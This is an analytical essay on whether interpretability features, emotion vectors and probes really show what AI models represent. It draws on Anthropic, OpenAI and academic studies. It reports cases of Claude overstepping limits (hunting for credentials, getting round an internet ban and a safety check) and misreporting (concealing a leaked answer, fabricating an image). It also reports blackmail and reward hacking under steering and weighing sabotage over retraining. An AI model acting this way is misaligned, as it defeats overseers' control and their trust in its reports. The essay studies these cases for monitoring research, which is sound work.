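Some of Anthropic's readings depend almost entirely on the label. In one training task, Claude had to delete some files, but a bug left it without the deletion tool, so it emptied them instead. A feature labelled "guilt and shame over moral wrongdoing" was active while it considered doing so. Anthropic took this to mean that the model represented emptying the files as morally wrong, and worried that rewarding it could teach Claude to ignore restrictions. But emptying a file is close to what the task required, and only the label suggests that Claude treated it as wrong. A feature that responds to falling short of an instruction might have been just as active.

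In another session, a user asked Claude to submit a bug fix, which required credentials it did not have. When the user insisted that Claude had done this before, Claude searched for credentials that nobody had given it. A feature for unsafe or risky code was active on and off, and peaked when Claude proposed the most drastic step. Anthropic considered this alongside the output of an activation verbalizer, a language model trained to describe the activity at a single token in prose. Its descriptions mentioned an attempt to extract secrets and included the word "risky". Anthropic concluded that Claude had some awareness that its actions might be unsafe or cross a boundary, but found no clear evidence that it knew they were wrong.

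The verbalizer is a useful check on the label because it doesn't use the label. But both tools rely on the same activity, so their outputs would refer to danger even if the activity reflected only a dangerous subject. Verbalizer outputs can also contain made-up details, so Anthropic gives more weight to concepts that recur across several tokens.

The two tools gave different results in a third case. An automated safety check blocked part of a script, and Claude agreed that the block was right but then tried to achieve the same result another way. Features for evasion, secrecy and policy violations were active, although the text mentioned none of these things, so the features were not just detecting words. The verbalizer's output described the workaround as legitimate and "the right call". Anthropic concluded that the features tracked the act of circumventing a check, not a belief that doing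 so was wrong. On that reading, an active "policy violation" feature does not show whether the model disapproves of what it is doing.

In the best-supported case, Anthropic had told Claude not to read certain database records, but a search that was accidentally too broad returned the answer they contained. No worrying features were active when Claude wrote the search. Once the answer appeared, features for cheating and for having privileged information became strongly active. Claude then submitted the answer without disclosing the leak. Features for avoiding suspicion were active as it reasoned openly that its margin of error should look "tight but not implausibly tight".

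The change within the episode is a good control because the task and the forbidden records stayed the same. Claude's written reasoning is better evidence of concealment than any feature, and it makes the features less necessary because anyone reading the transcript could see what was going on. The features matter more where Anthropic's interpretation goes beyond the text. Claude had reasoned that the leak was unintentional, which was true. Anthropic's suggestion that Claude regarded this explanation as a somewhat disingenuous excuse rests almost entirely on the labels of the active features, "just following orders" and theft rationalization.

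### Features that respond to the wrong things

A feature's label can differ greatly from what the feature detects. *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins* (Ronge, Maier and Eberhardt, 2026) examined public autoencoders for Llama 3.1 8B, with about 32,000 features for each of the model's 32 layers. Some features behaved as their labels suggested. A coffee feature was active on English, German and Japanese passages about coffee, and adding it changed the model's stated favourite drink from a margarita to coffee.

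Another feature, labelled "references to coffee", was active on the letters "coff", including in "coffin". When Ronge and colleagues subtracted it, the model completed a sentence about a funeral with words such as "casket" instead of "coffin".

A feature labelled "references to exposure to hazards or influential experiences" is a more worrying example. It was active on the word "exposure" in almost any sense, including a photographer's exposure settings. In a transcript about dangerous chemicals, it would look like a good danger detector. A feature for drinks, "particularly wine and coffee", was not active on the word "coffee" on its own but was active on "cup of poison".

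Small differences between labels were unreliable too. Ronge and colleagues took five coffee features from one layer and chose ten terms to suit each label. The matching feature was the most active one for only two of the five lists. An investigator should therefore be careful about distinguishing, say, "strategic manipulation" from "avoiding suspicion" by their labels alone.

These examples were selected, so they show that bad labels are easy to find but not how common they are. They also come from a small model, and the "coff" feature was in a late layer, close to where the model outputs its next token. Anthropic's features came from about two-thirds of the way through its model, where features are more likely to be abstract. But depth doesn't guarantee a good label, because the exposure feature was in the same middle layer as the coffee feature, which did fit its label. Some faults matter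 less for Anthropic's monitoring. For example, one feature labelled as about climate change was active on about 97% of tokens, but a percentile threshold compares each feature with its own usual level.

Ronge and colleagues recommend focusing less on what a feature represents and more on what happens when researchers change it. They compare this to approving a drug on evidence of its effects without fully understanding how it works. But their steering results were erratic. Adding a tennis feature at strength 1 changed the model's favourite sport from baseball to soccer, and the answer became tennis only at strength 2. Adding a feature for coffee's effects on health produced coffee at strength 5 but tea at strength 6.

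### When steering agrees with the label

Steering gave a much clearer result in OpenAI's *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025). The researchers induced emergent misalignment in versions of GPT-4o, then looked for features that had become more active. They called the most influential one "toxic persona" because it was most active on quotations from morally questionable characters. Adding this feature to the original model produced misaligned answers, and subtracting it from the misaligned models made such answers less common.

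This is good evidence that the feature helps to control the behaviour. It is weaker evidence that the model has adopted a persona, since a feature for the way villains talk would probably have the same effects. It also isn't evidence of a concept of harm. Some of the other features the researchers found related to sarcasm, and a feature for sarcasm can lead a model to give terrible advice without representing harm. The pruning results are compatible with this, because the weights behind emergent misalignment mostly differed from those behind harmful answers to harmful requests.

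### The "unsafe and risky code" feature

Anthropic steered the "unsafe and risky code" feature in the session where Claude had looked for credentials. If the label describes what the feature makes Claude do, adding the feature should increase the search and subtracting it should reduce it. If the feature is a warning, the effects should be reversed.

Both predictions were wrong. When Anthropic subtracted the feature, Claude did not consider the search and approached the task by ordinary means. Adding a moderate amount of the feature also made the search less common, but this time because Claude more often stopped, called the task unsafe and declined to continue. This happened at steering strengths well below those needed to make the output incoherent. Anthropic also reports, without giving figures, that in some other settings moderate steering made the bad action more common, while stronger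 steering suppressed it by causing refusals.

Anthropic believes that such features have a dual role. They represent the action itself, so adding a little makes the idea more salient and Claude more likely to act on it. They also carry a negative connotation, which at higher levels triggers guilt or refusal. Some invented numbers show how the two effects could combine:

| | Subtracted | Unsteered | A little added | A lot added |
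|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude considers the action | 20% | 60% | 90% | 100% |
| It refuses, having considered it | 0% | 10% | 20% | 90% |
| It takes the action | 20% | 54% | 72% | 10% |

The last row is the chance of considering the action times the chance of not refusing. This might also explain why the credential session showed no initial rise. If Claude was already almost certain to consider the search, adding the feature could only increase refusals.

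The explanation is plausible, but it could fit almost any curve, because the two effects can have any strength. In support, Anthropic reports that the ten emotion vectors (directions in the model's activity that correspond to emotions) most similar to the feature were all negative in valence and high in arousal. The top three were "hateful", "disgusted" and "enraged", each with a cosine similarity of 0.13.

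That similarity is small. Its square is 0.017, so each of these vectors accounts for less than 2% of the feature's squared length. It is probably not a coincidence, since random directions in a space of several thousand dimensions typically have similarities of only 0.01 or 0.02. But the vectors for hatred, disgust and rage are similar to each other, so the ten matches are not independent evidence. A better test would be to remove the part of the feature that lies along the negative emotions and steer again. If the refusals disappeared but the initial rise remained, Anthropic's account would be much stronger.

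The steering results suggest that the label roughly describes the feature's subject but not its effect. An investigator who sees this feature active in an ordinary transcript can't tell from the label whether Claude is about to take a risk or decline one. The steering curve can't settle this either, because steering adds the same amount at every token, while natural activity varies. The feature also appears to combine subject matter, unpleasant tone and a route to refusal. A single direction can evidently involve all three, even though they are rival explanations of a shared harm feature.

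Anthropic found that the causal effects of individual features often changed during post-training, the stage that turns a model into an assistant. A label that steering had confirmed in one version of the model would therefore need checking again in the next.

### Emotion vectors

The emotion vectors come from a method developed on Claude Sonnet 4.5 in *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model* (Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues, 2026). For each of 171 emotion words, the model wrote 1,200 short stories about a character who felt that emotion. The researchers averaged the model's activity over the stories for each emotion and subtracted the average over all emotions. They also removed the main directions along which activity varied in emotionally neutral text.

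One test changes only a drug dose. A user cheerfully reports that some Tylenol (paracetamol) has taken all the pain away, and asks for help getting more. The dose is either 1,000 milligrams, which is safe, or 8,000, which is life-threatening. The two versions hardly differed in early layers, but in later layers the "terrified" vector was more active for the larger dose, especially just before the assistant's reply.

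Changing only one digit makes this a better control than most in the study of harm features. Neither alarming vocabulary nor the user's tone, which is happy in both versions, can explain the difference. But the larger dose is both more dangerous and more frightening, so a vector for danger would pass the same test. Researchers could separate fear from danger with a prompt about someone terrified of a harmless moth.

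Sofroniew and colleagues also found that the vectors track whichever emotion is relevant at that point in the text, whether it belongs to the user, a fictional character or the assistant. So an active "guilty" vector is not evidence that the assistant is the guilty party. The team tried to train a separate probe for emotions that a speaker has but may not show. On new dialogues in which speakers hid their feelings, the probe chose the right emotion out of 15 in 76% of cases, but the ordinary documents that activated it most had little emotional content. The team suspected that the probe had learned quirks of its training data.

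The original vectors did affect behaviour. In one scenario, an assistant learns that the executive in charge of replacing it is having an affair. The assistant blackmailed the executive in 22% of unsteered runs, 72% with the "desperate" vector added and none with it subtracted. Reward hacking on impossible coding tasks also rose from about 5% to 70% when the same vector was strongly added rather than strongly subtracted.

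As the strength of the "angry" vector increased, blackmail became more common and then less common, much like the rise and fall that Anthropic reported for transgressive features, but for a different reason. At high strengths, the assistant was so angry in its reasoning that it told the whole company about the affair, which gave up its leverage and so did not count as blackmail. A rise and fall therefore does not by itself indicate guilt, and a drop in one kind of bad action may only mean that another has replaced it. Anthropic did count refusals separately in the credential session, which makes that result easier to interpret.

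Similar emotions can also have opposite effects in different tasks. In Sonnet 4.5, adding "calm" reduced both blackmail and reward hacking. In Mythos Preview, adding "peaceful" or "relaxed" made destructive actions more common, such as deleting files the user had not asked to delete, and Claude deliberated less before acting. Adding vectors for frustration, paranoia, caution or perfectionism had the opposite effect.

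Peiris (2026), in *Functional Emotions or Situational Contexts?*, suggests that the model might represent situations, such as running out of options or managing a known violation while someone is watching, rather than emotions as such. Because people describe situations in emotional language, emotion vectors would capture only part of these representations. That would explain why paranoia, an emotion, and perfectionism, a character trait, have the same effect, since both belong to situations that call for care.

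Peiris proposes running emotion probes on the cases where Claude covered up its actions. Anthropic published feature and verbalizer readings for these cases, but no emotion readings. If the emotion probe readings stayed flat while the concealment features were active, a monitor based on emotions would miss some of the most worrying behaviour. Peiris also suggests measuring how similar the concealment features are to the emotion vectors, and checking whether features for reward hacking become active before the "desperate" vector rises.

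These are good tests of monitoring, but they are less decisive about emotions, because the situational account could also explain any response from the emotion probes.

Some of the arguments for the situational account are also weak. Peiris finds it odd that "satisfied" and "hopeful" vectors rose as Claude presented an incorrect proof, but people are often satisfied with incorrect proofs. Peiris also writes that steering with desperation changed the tone of the output but not the outcome. However, Sofroniew and colleagues reported that it led to far more reward hacking, with no visible sign of desperation in the example they describe.

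### "It is aware"

In June 2026, Anthropic made a stronger claim about a newer model. The summary of Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 says that Mythos 5 sometimes takes reckless or destructive actions for its users, and that interpretability analyses indicate "it is aware that these actions are transgressive". The card's list of key findings limits this claim to "some cases", and the technical section warns that the descriptions of activity behind such claims are not reliable readouts of the model's thoughts. On 25 June, Anthropic (2026) corrected the summary's description of alignment risk from "low" to "very low", but its list of corrections does not mention the sentence about awareness.

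Anthropic had also changed its methods since April. It trained probes for the concepts of interest and ran them on every transcript for most of post-training, instead of looking for matching autoencoder features and sampling transcripts occasionally. A Claude-based investigator then examined the worrying transcripts, mainly using prose descriptions from a natural language autoencoder. Anthropic did not train the model directly on the probe scores, because doing so would have rewarded the model for evading the probes.

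A probe is trained to detect a chosen concept, so nobody has to guess its label afterwards, but it can still respond to something else. For example, a probe trained to detect "feeling bored" unexpectedly flagged a case of reward hacking. This is mildly encouraging for emotion-based monitoring, but boredom is a poor explanation of the reward hacking.

The inference from these readings to awareness seems to go like this:

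1. While Claude takes a reckless action, readings of its activity mention rule-breaking.
2. They would rarely do so unless Claude represented the action as breaking a rule.
3. So Claude represents the action as breaking a rule.
4. A model that does this while acting is aware that its action is transgressive.

The first premise is true of the cases Anthropic presents, but these are not a random sample. Anthropic used probes to select high-scoring transcripts and told the investigator to look for conflicts between Claude's activity and its stated reasoning. The examples therefore support the claim about "some cases". The broader claim in the summary would need evidence of what proportion of Claude's reckless actions show such signs.

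Premise 2 is about specificity. Anthropic did use a control for a related question, whether Mythos Preview suspected that it was being tested. Signs of suspicion appeared in 7.6% of turns in simulated tests, but in only seven of about 2,700 turns in Anthropic staff's coding sessions. This contrast is strong, although a separate probe for the same suspicion agreed only weakly with the prose descriptions.

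A similar control for rule-breaking would keep the action the same and change whether it was allowed. In one of the June cases, Claude got round a ban on direct internet access while describing its next step as a connection check. Descriptions of its activity called the step a deliberate "hack". The command itself is good evidence that Claude was trying to get past a filter. Researchers could test whether it also registered the ban by running the same task with internet access allowed and a faulty filter in the way. If the descriptions still mentioned a hack, they would reflect the technique Claude used rather than the fact that it broke a rule.

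In another case, Claude described an image in detail although none was present, and descriptions of its internal activity repeatedly mentioned fabrication. This case would be even easier to check, because researchers could supply the image and see whether the mentions of fabrication disappeared.

In one conversation about retraining, Claude calmly declined to consent and ruled out sabotage, but descriptions of its internal activity mentioned weighing sabotage. Anthropic warned that the tool that produced these descriptions might just have picked up associations from the subject of the conversation. The same could happen in any transcript that contains a rule and a way around it.

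Premise 4 depends on what "aware" means. In a modest sense that leaves consciousness aside, a model is aware of a rule only if it uses the rule in several tasks, the same standard that applies to a harm concept. Claude might show this by holding back, changing its plan or answering correctly when asked whether the step was allowed.

Anthropic has some behavioural evidence of this kind. In tests on its internal systems, Claude models that had used off-limits data were less likely to admit it when the instructions called such use "cheating". The word itself might have this effect, even if the models had no view about the act. Mythos 5 was much more likely than earlier models to volunteer that it had seen leaked information.

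The best causal evidence comes from steering Mythos Preview. Strengthening the "unsafe and risky code" feature made Claude stop and call the task unsafe, so this kind of information can affect what it does. In the unsteered session, the same feature was active but Claude carried on. Claude may have known about the risk and gone ahead, or the feature may have been too weak to have any effect.

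## How far do the lessons of brain imaging apply to language models?

Anthropic could rerun Claude's session with a feature strengthened or weakened and see what changed, which nobody could have done with a volunteer in a pain study. Language models are much easier to study than brains, so brain imaging's warnings about the limits of scanners and the patience of volunteers don't apply to them. But the problem of reverse inference remains, and features present some difficulties that voxels do not.

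### What is easier to study in a model

McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) point out in *The Hydra Effect* that neural networks reverse the usual difficulties of finding causes. Researchers know every connection, can intervene as often as they like and can read all of the activity at once, whereas a voxel in a brain scan pools hundreds of thousands of neurons. But few of the numbers they read from a network have an obvious meaning, and nobody is sure how to group them.

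Prompts are also nearly unlimited. Mouraux and colleagues gave each volunteer 32 stimuli of each kind, and people in scanners get tired and learn what to expect. A model starts each conversation afresh, so a researcher can run 10,000 prompts in any order. *Predictive models avoid excessive reductionism in cognitive neuroimaging* (Varoquaux and Poldrack, 2018) argues that decoding can reveal what a brain structure does only if researchers test it across a very broad range of tasks. Brain researchers approximate that range by pooling studies that other people designed for other purposes, whereas an interpretability team can write the prompts it needs.

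Researchers can measure a feature's base rate by counting how often it is active overall. *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues, 2026) did this for one layer of GPT-2, where the most reproducible features were active on an average of 0.44% of tokens. Rare activity can be much stronger evidence than common activity. Activity in the insula could at most triple the probability of love, while a feature that is active in 0.5% of conversations could in principle raise a probability 200-fold.

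How common a feature appears depends heavily on whether we count tokens or conversations, though. If a feature's activity were scattered at random over 0.44% of tokens, it would be active in 89% of 500-token conversations (1 − 0.9956⁵⁰⁰). Real activity comes in clusters, so the true figure would be lower, but a feature that is rare per token may still be common per conversation. Someone also still has to judge how many of the conversations are harmful, because the feature's frequency doesn't measure that.

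Finally, researchers can repeat an intervention exactly. They can run the same prompt through the same weights with one feature changed, and any difference in the model's activity must come from that change. Neurologists rarely have a scan from before a patient's injury to compare with. Researchers can also examine a copy of the model from before training, as Maruyama and Pace did, but no one can do this for an adult brain.

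### Cheaper controls for the same inference

A complete record of a model's activity does not make reverse inference valid, because the problem is the choice of prompts. Researchers can use the record to measure sensitivity and specificity very precisely, but only for the prompts they chose.

Good controls are easier to run on language models than on people. Pain researchers had to find people with a rare mutation to rule out the objection that their stimuli were slightly painful, whereas an interpretability team only has to write the prompts for the two-by-two design. A missing control is therefore harder to excuse in a study of a language model than in a brain-imaging study from 2003.

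Pain researchers had an advantage because they could ask volunteers how salient each stimulus was. A model can also rate how alarming a prompt is, but it has learned from human writing what people would say, so its rating may reveal little about its own processing.

### Features depend on the tool that finds them

Features are much finer than voxels, but they can be harder to find again. A voxel's borders come from the scanner's grid, so another laboratory can scan roughly the same place, whereas a second autoencoder may not find a feature that the first one found. *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* (Paulo and Belrose, 2025) compares autoencoders trained on the same model and the same data, differing only in the random seed that set their starting weights. When autoencoders with 131,000 features were trained on Llama 3 8B, only 30% of the features were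 shared across seeds.

Gerasimov and colleagues trained 96 autoencoders that differed only in their seeds. On average, a feature reappeared in about 75% of the other runs, but many features recurred nearly every time and a smaller number almost never did. The 75% is not directly comparable with Paulo and Belrose's 30%, because the models and autoencoders differed. The unstable features mattered less to the model's predictions and tended to track spelling. The word "substring" appeared in 38.9% of their automatic descriptions, compared with 11.3% for stable features. A harm feature that disappears with a new seed may well be another detector of letters, like the one for "harmonica".

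But the subspace that the features covered together did recur, even though the individual features did not, so an unstable feature isn't necessarily noise. Two different sets of features can describe the same subspace correctly without having any feature in common. *Interpreting encoding and decoding models* (Kriegeskorte and Douglas, 2019) discusses the same mistake in brain research under the name "feature fallacy". The fallacy is to conclude that the brain uses a set of features because they predict its activity well, when many other sets would have predicted it equally well.

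An autoencoder can also score well on the usual measures without having found reproducible features. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues, 2026) compared an autoencoder trained on 500 million tokens with others trained on far less data. On Gemma 2 2B, those trained on 5 million tokens reconstructed the model's activity almost as well, but only 2% of their features strictly matched the larger run's. With 50 million tokens, 29% did. Scores for automatic labels did not consistently improve with more data, so a high label score is no sign that a feature would recur in another run.

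The features an autoencoder finds also depend on how many it can learn. In *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) found that larger autoencoders split some features, add others that smaller ones missed, and fuse features together. Fusion happens because training rewards having few features active at once. For example, with three colours and three shapes, a small autoencoder might learn six features and use two for a blue square, while a larger one can learn all nine combinations and use only one.

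The same could happen to harm. Suppose a model represents each prompt by its subject (malware, poison or race) and by whether it is harmful. A small autoencoder might learn four features, three for the subjects and one for harm. A larger one might learn six, one for each combination, such as "harmful, malware" and "harmless, malware", so no feature would be active on more than one kind of harm. Two researchers studying the same model would then disagree about whether harms share a feature because they used autoencoders of different sizes.

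Leask and colleagues also trained a second autoencoder on the feature directions of the first. It broke a feature for Albert Einstein into parts for science, famous people, German things and words beginning with a capital E, among others. These parts are a rough account, since the second autoencoder captured only about 55% of the variation in the directions. If separate features for malware, poison and racial abuse all contained the same part, that would be evidence that these harms share something even if they share no single feature. Researchers would then have to check whether features for funerals and battlefields also contain that part.

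Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026), in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, are more optimistic. They argue that if models build their activity from a fixed set of basic features, larger autoencoders should recover more of them, starting with the most common. About 70% of the features in their 4,000-feature autoencoders had matches in every larger autoencoder, up to 131,000 features. Their theory also predicts that a broad feature that disappears by splitting into narrower ones should return once the autoencoder is large enough to hold both it and its parts. They found cases of this among features for geography, biological species and the opening letters of words.

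These results come from two embedding models, which turn text into lists of numbers for search and comparison rather than writing answers. If the results hold for chat models, instability is less of an obstacle than it looks, and a harm feature that persists from small autoencoders to very large ones would be a much better candidate for something the model really has. For now, anyone who reports such a feature should at least check a few random seeds and autoencoder sizes.

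### Compensation after damage

Interventions on models are exact, but their results can still be misleading. McGrath and colleagues disabled single attention layers in a seven-billion-parameter language model and found that later layers partly made up for the loss. In the middle of the model, where this was strongest, they restored about 70% of the lost effect. *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (Rushing and Nanda, 2024) reports similar repair after disabling single attention heads, the units that make up an attention layer. The amount of repair varied greatly from prompt to prompt, and sometimes the model did better without the head.

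*Every Ablation Is a Dose* (Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu, 2026) explains that components which seem to compensate for a disabled one were already offsetting part of its effect. This is simpler than supposing that a reserve component switches on when another fails. Suppose one component adds 5 points to the score of an answer and a second subtracts 40% of whatever the first adds, so that together they add 3. When researchers disable the first, the second has nothing left to subtract, so the score falls by 3 instead of 5 and the first component looks less important than it was.

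Ahmad and colleagues tested whether reserve components switch on, using four models that judged whether statements were true. They moved the activity of the neurons that accounted for most of the verdict in steps, from its value for a true statement towards its value for a matching false one, rather than deleting those neurons. If reserves were switching on, the other components should have changed abruptly at some point. In 68 of 81 cases, the component's response followed a straight line, and 52 of those components had opposed the verdict from the start. The researchers had selected components linked to words about truth, so the proportion may differ for other components.

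Briefly silencing a brain region can also make its role look larger than it is. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (Hu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) describes experiments on zebra finches in which briefly silencing one region disrupted the birds' song at once, but birds that had permanently lost the region soon sang again. The sudden silencing had evidently disturbed other regions that the song depends on.

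Compensation matters most when an intervention on a harm feature seems to have no effect. If researchers subtract the feature and the model recognises harm as well as before, the model may not use the feature, or other components may have compensated for its loss. The same doubt applies to the abilities that survived Orgad and colleagues' pruning, but not to the large fall in harmful answers, because compensation normally hides effects.

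### Information that is present but not used

Kriegeskorte and Douglas use photographs of a cat and a dog to explain the limits of decoding. A decoder could tell the two apart from activity in the retina, because they produce different patterns of light, but the retina doesn't sort animals into species. To show that a brain region distinguishes cats from dogs, researchers have to test the decoder on animals it has not seen. Even if the decoder succeeds, it might be relying on the shape of the ears.

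A simulation with numbers shows how far decoding can go wrong. It treated the 17 binary digits of each number from 0 to 99,999 as activity in 17 voxels. A simple statistical model learned to predict this "activity" from the five decimal digits, using 90% of the numbers, and then predicted it for the rest. On average, its prediction was closer to the correct binary code than to about 70% of the other codes, compared with 50% for guessing. A researcher who got this result from a brain region might have concluded that the region represents decimal digits, but binary code contains none. The prediction works because the two systems are related. For instance, a number with a large first decimal digit usually has a 1 at the start of its binary code.

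Harm and alarm are related in the same loose way, so decoding either one from a model's activity does not prove that the model represents it.

Kriegeskorte and Douglas recommend comparing several models of the same activity, and call it a fallacy to treat one model's success as support for that model. For example, a significant linear correlation shows that two quantities are related, but not that the relation is a straight line. To apply this to a harm feature, researchers could have people rate the same prompts for harm, alarm and unpleasantness, then check which ratings best predict the feature's activity. This study would be inexpensive and more informative than another probe with 99% accuracy.

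A language model may not use the information that a probe finds in it. Hu and colleagues cite research in which models encoded grammatical and other linguistic properties that their task did not require, and in which a probe's accuracy was a poor guide to how much the information mattered to the model's behaviour. Researchers can use interventions to settle whether the information is used much more easily in models than in people, as long as they allow for other parts of the model compensating for the change.

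### Five principles, applied to a harm feature

Hu and colleagues compare the history of neuroscience with that of interpretability and derive five principles for getting from an observation to a mechanism. They add a preliminary principle that every result depends on how researchers measured it. Llorente-Saguer's harm directions, for example, depended on the method of measurement.

One principle is to treat the unit of explanation, such as a single neuron or feature, as a hypothesis. In the prefrontal cortex, researchers could still decode what task an animal was doing after excluding every neuron that responded selectively to it. The claim "this feature represents harm" assumes that a single feature is the right unit. Shah and colleagues' results are evidence against that assumption, because new probes could still detect harm after the original directions were removed.

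The second principle is that a system can contain information it doesn't use, and the third is that a feature can have an effect without having a particular role. If a model refuses less after researchers subtract a harm feature, the feature has an effect, but its role is still unknown. Researchers should therefore say in advance what else should change, such as the model's ranking of accidents, and what should not, such as its answers about grammar.

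Fourth, researchers should find out how the parts depend on each other. Hu and colleagues describe a region on both sides of the mouse brain that is active while the animal prepares a movement. When researchers briefly silenced one side, its activity soon recovered, but when they silenced both, it did not recover before the movement was due. Each side had evidently been able to restore the other. A similar test is possible in Claude, where, according to Lindsey and colleagues, features for particular dangers feed a general one. Silencing the malware feature should weaken the general feature's response to malware requests but not to hate speech.

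The last principle is to look for what stays the same across conditions and reconsider the unit of analysis accordingly. If a harm feature disappears with a new seed but its subspace remains, the claim should be about the subspace. The claim should be limited to one model if neither the feature nor the subspace appears in others.

These principles are sensible but lack detail, and none of them deals directly with false alarms, the original problem with reverse inference. The earlier *An Inner Interpretability Framework for AI Inspired by Lessons from Cognitive Neuroscience* (Vilas, Adolfi and colleagues, 2024) fills part of this gap by calling for severe tests, which a wrong hypothesis would probably fail. Suppose a true harm feature would pass a comparison of AdvBench with Alpaca 95% of the time, and so would a feature for salience. The Bayes factor for passing is then 1, so the result gives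 no evidence for one over the other. If the harm feature would also pass the two-by-two design 95% of the time, but the salience feature would pass it only 5% of the time, the factor is 19.

Vilas and colleagues also want explanations at four levels: what the system computes and why, the steps it takes, the basic operations behind those steps, and the parts of the network that carry them out. For the advertisement about bleach and ammonia, the computation is to judge whether an answer would hurt someone. The steps might be to identify the two products, recall that they react, recognise the gas as poisonous and connect that to the customer. The claim "this feature represents harm" identifies a part of the network and a computation, but leaves out the steps and basic operations. Vilas and colleagues accept incomplete explanations as a beginning, but this one doesn't explain how the model arrives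 at the judgement.

### What a paper should report

A paper that claims to have found a feature for harm should report:

- How often the feature is active on each kind of harmless prompt, including alarming ones. Without this, readers may mistake salience for harm.
- Its results on kinds of harm and sources of text that played no part in finding it. Otherwise it may have picked up the style of one collection.
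- What share of its alarms would be correct at a realistic rate of harmful requests. A balanced test set makes almost any feature look like a good alarm.
- The same measurements on an untrained copy of the model and, where one exists, a copy from before safety training. These guard against crediting the model with differences in vocabulary, or with a concept of harm when it has only learned what to refuse.
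- Whether the feature recurs with other seeds and in larger and smaller autoencoders. If it doesn't, the finding may be about the autoencoder.
- What happens to tasks other than refusing when researchers add or subtract the feature at several strengths, and how the rest of the model responds. This prevents confusing information the model contains with information it uses, and overlooking a feature whose loss other components hide.
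- Which rival explanations the researchers tested, and what result would have made them give up the label. A label that no result could overturn is not a finding.
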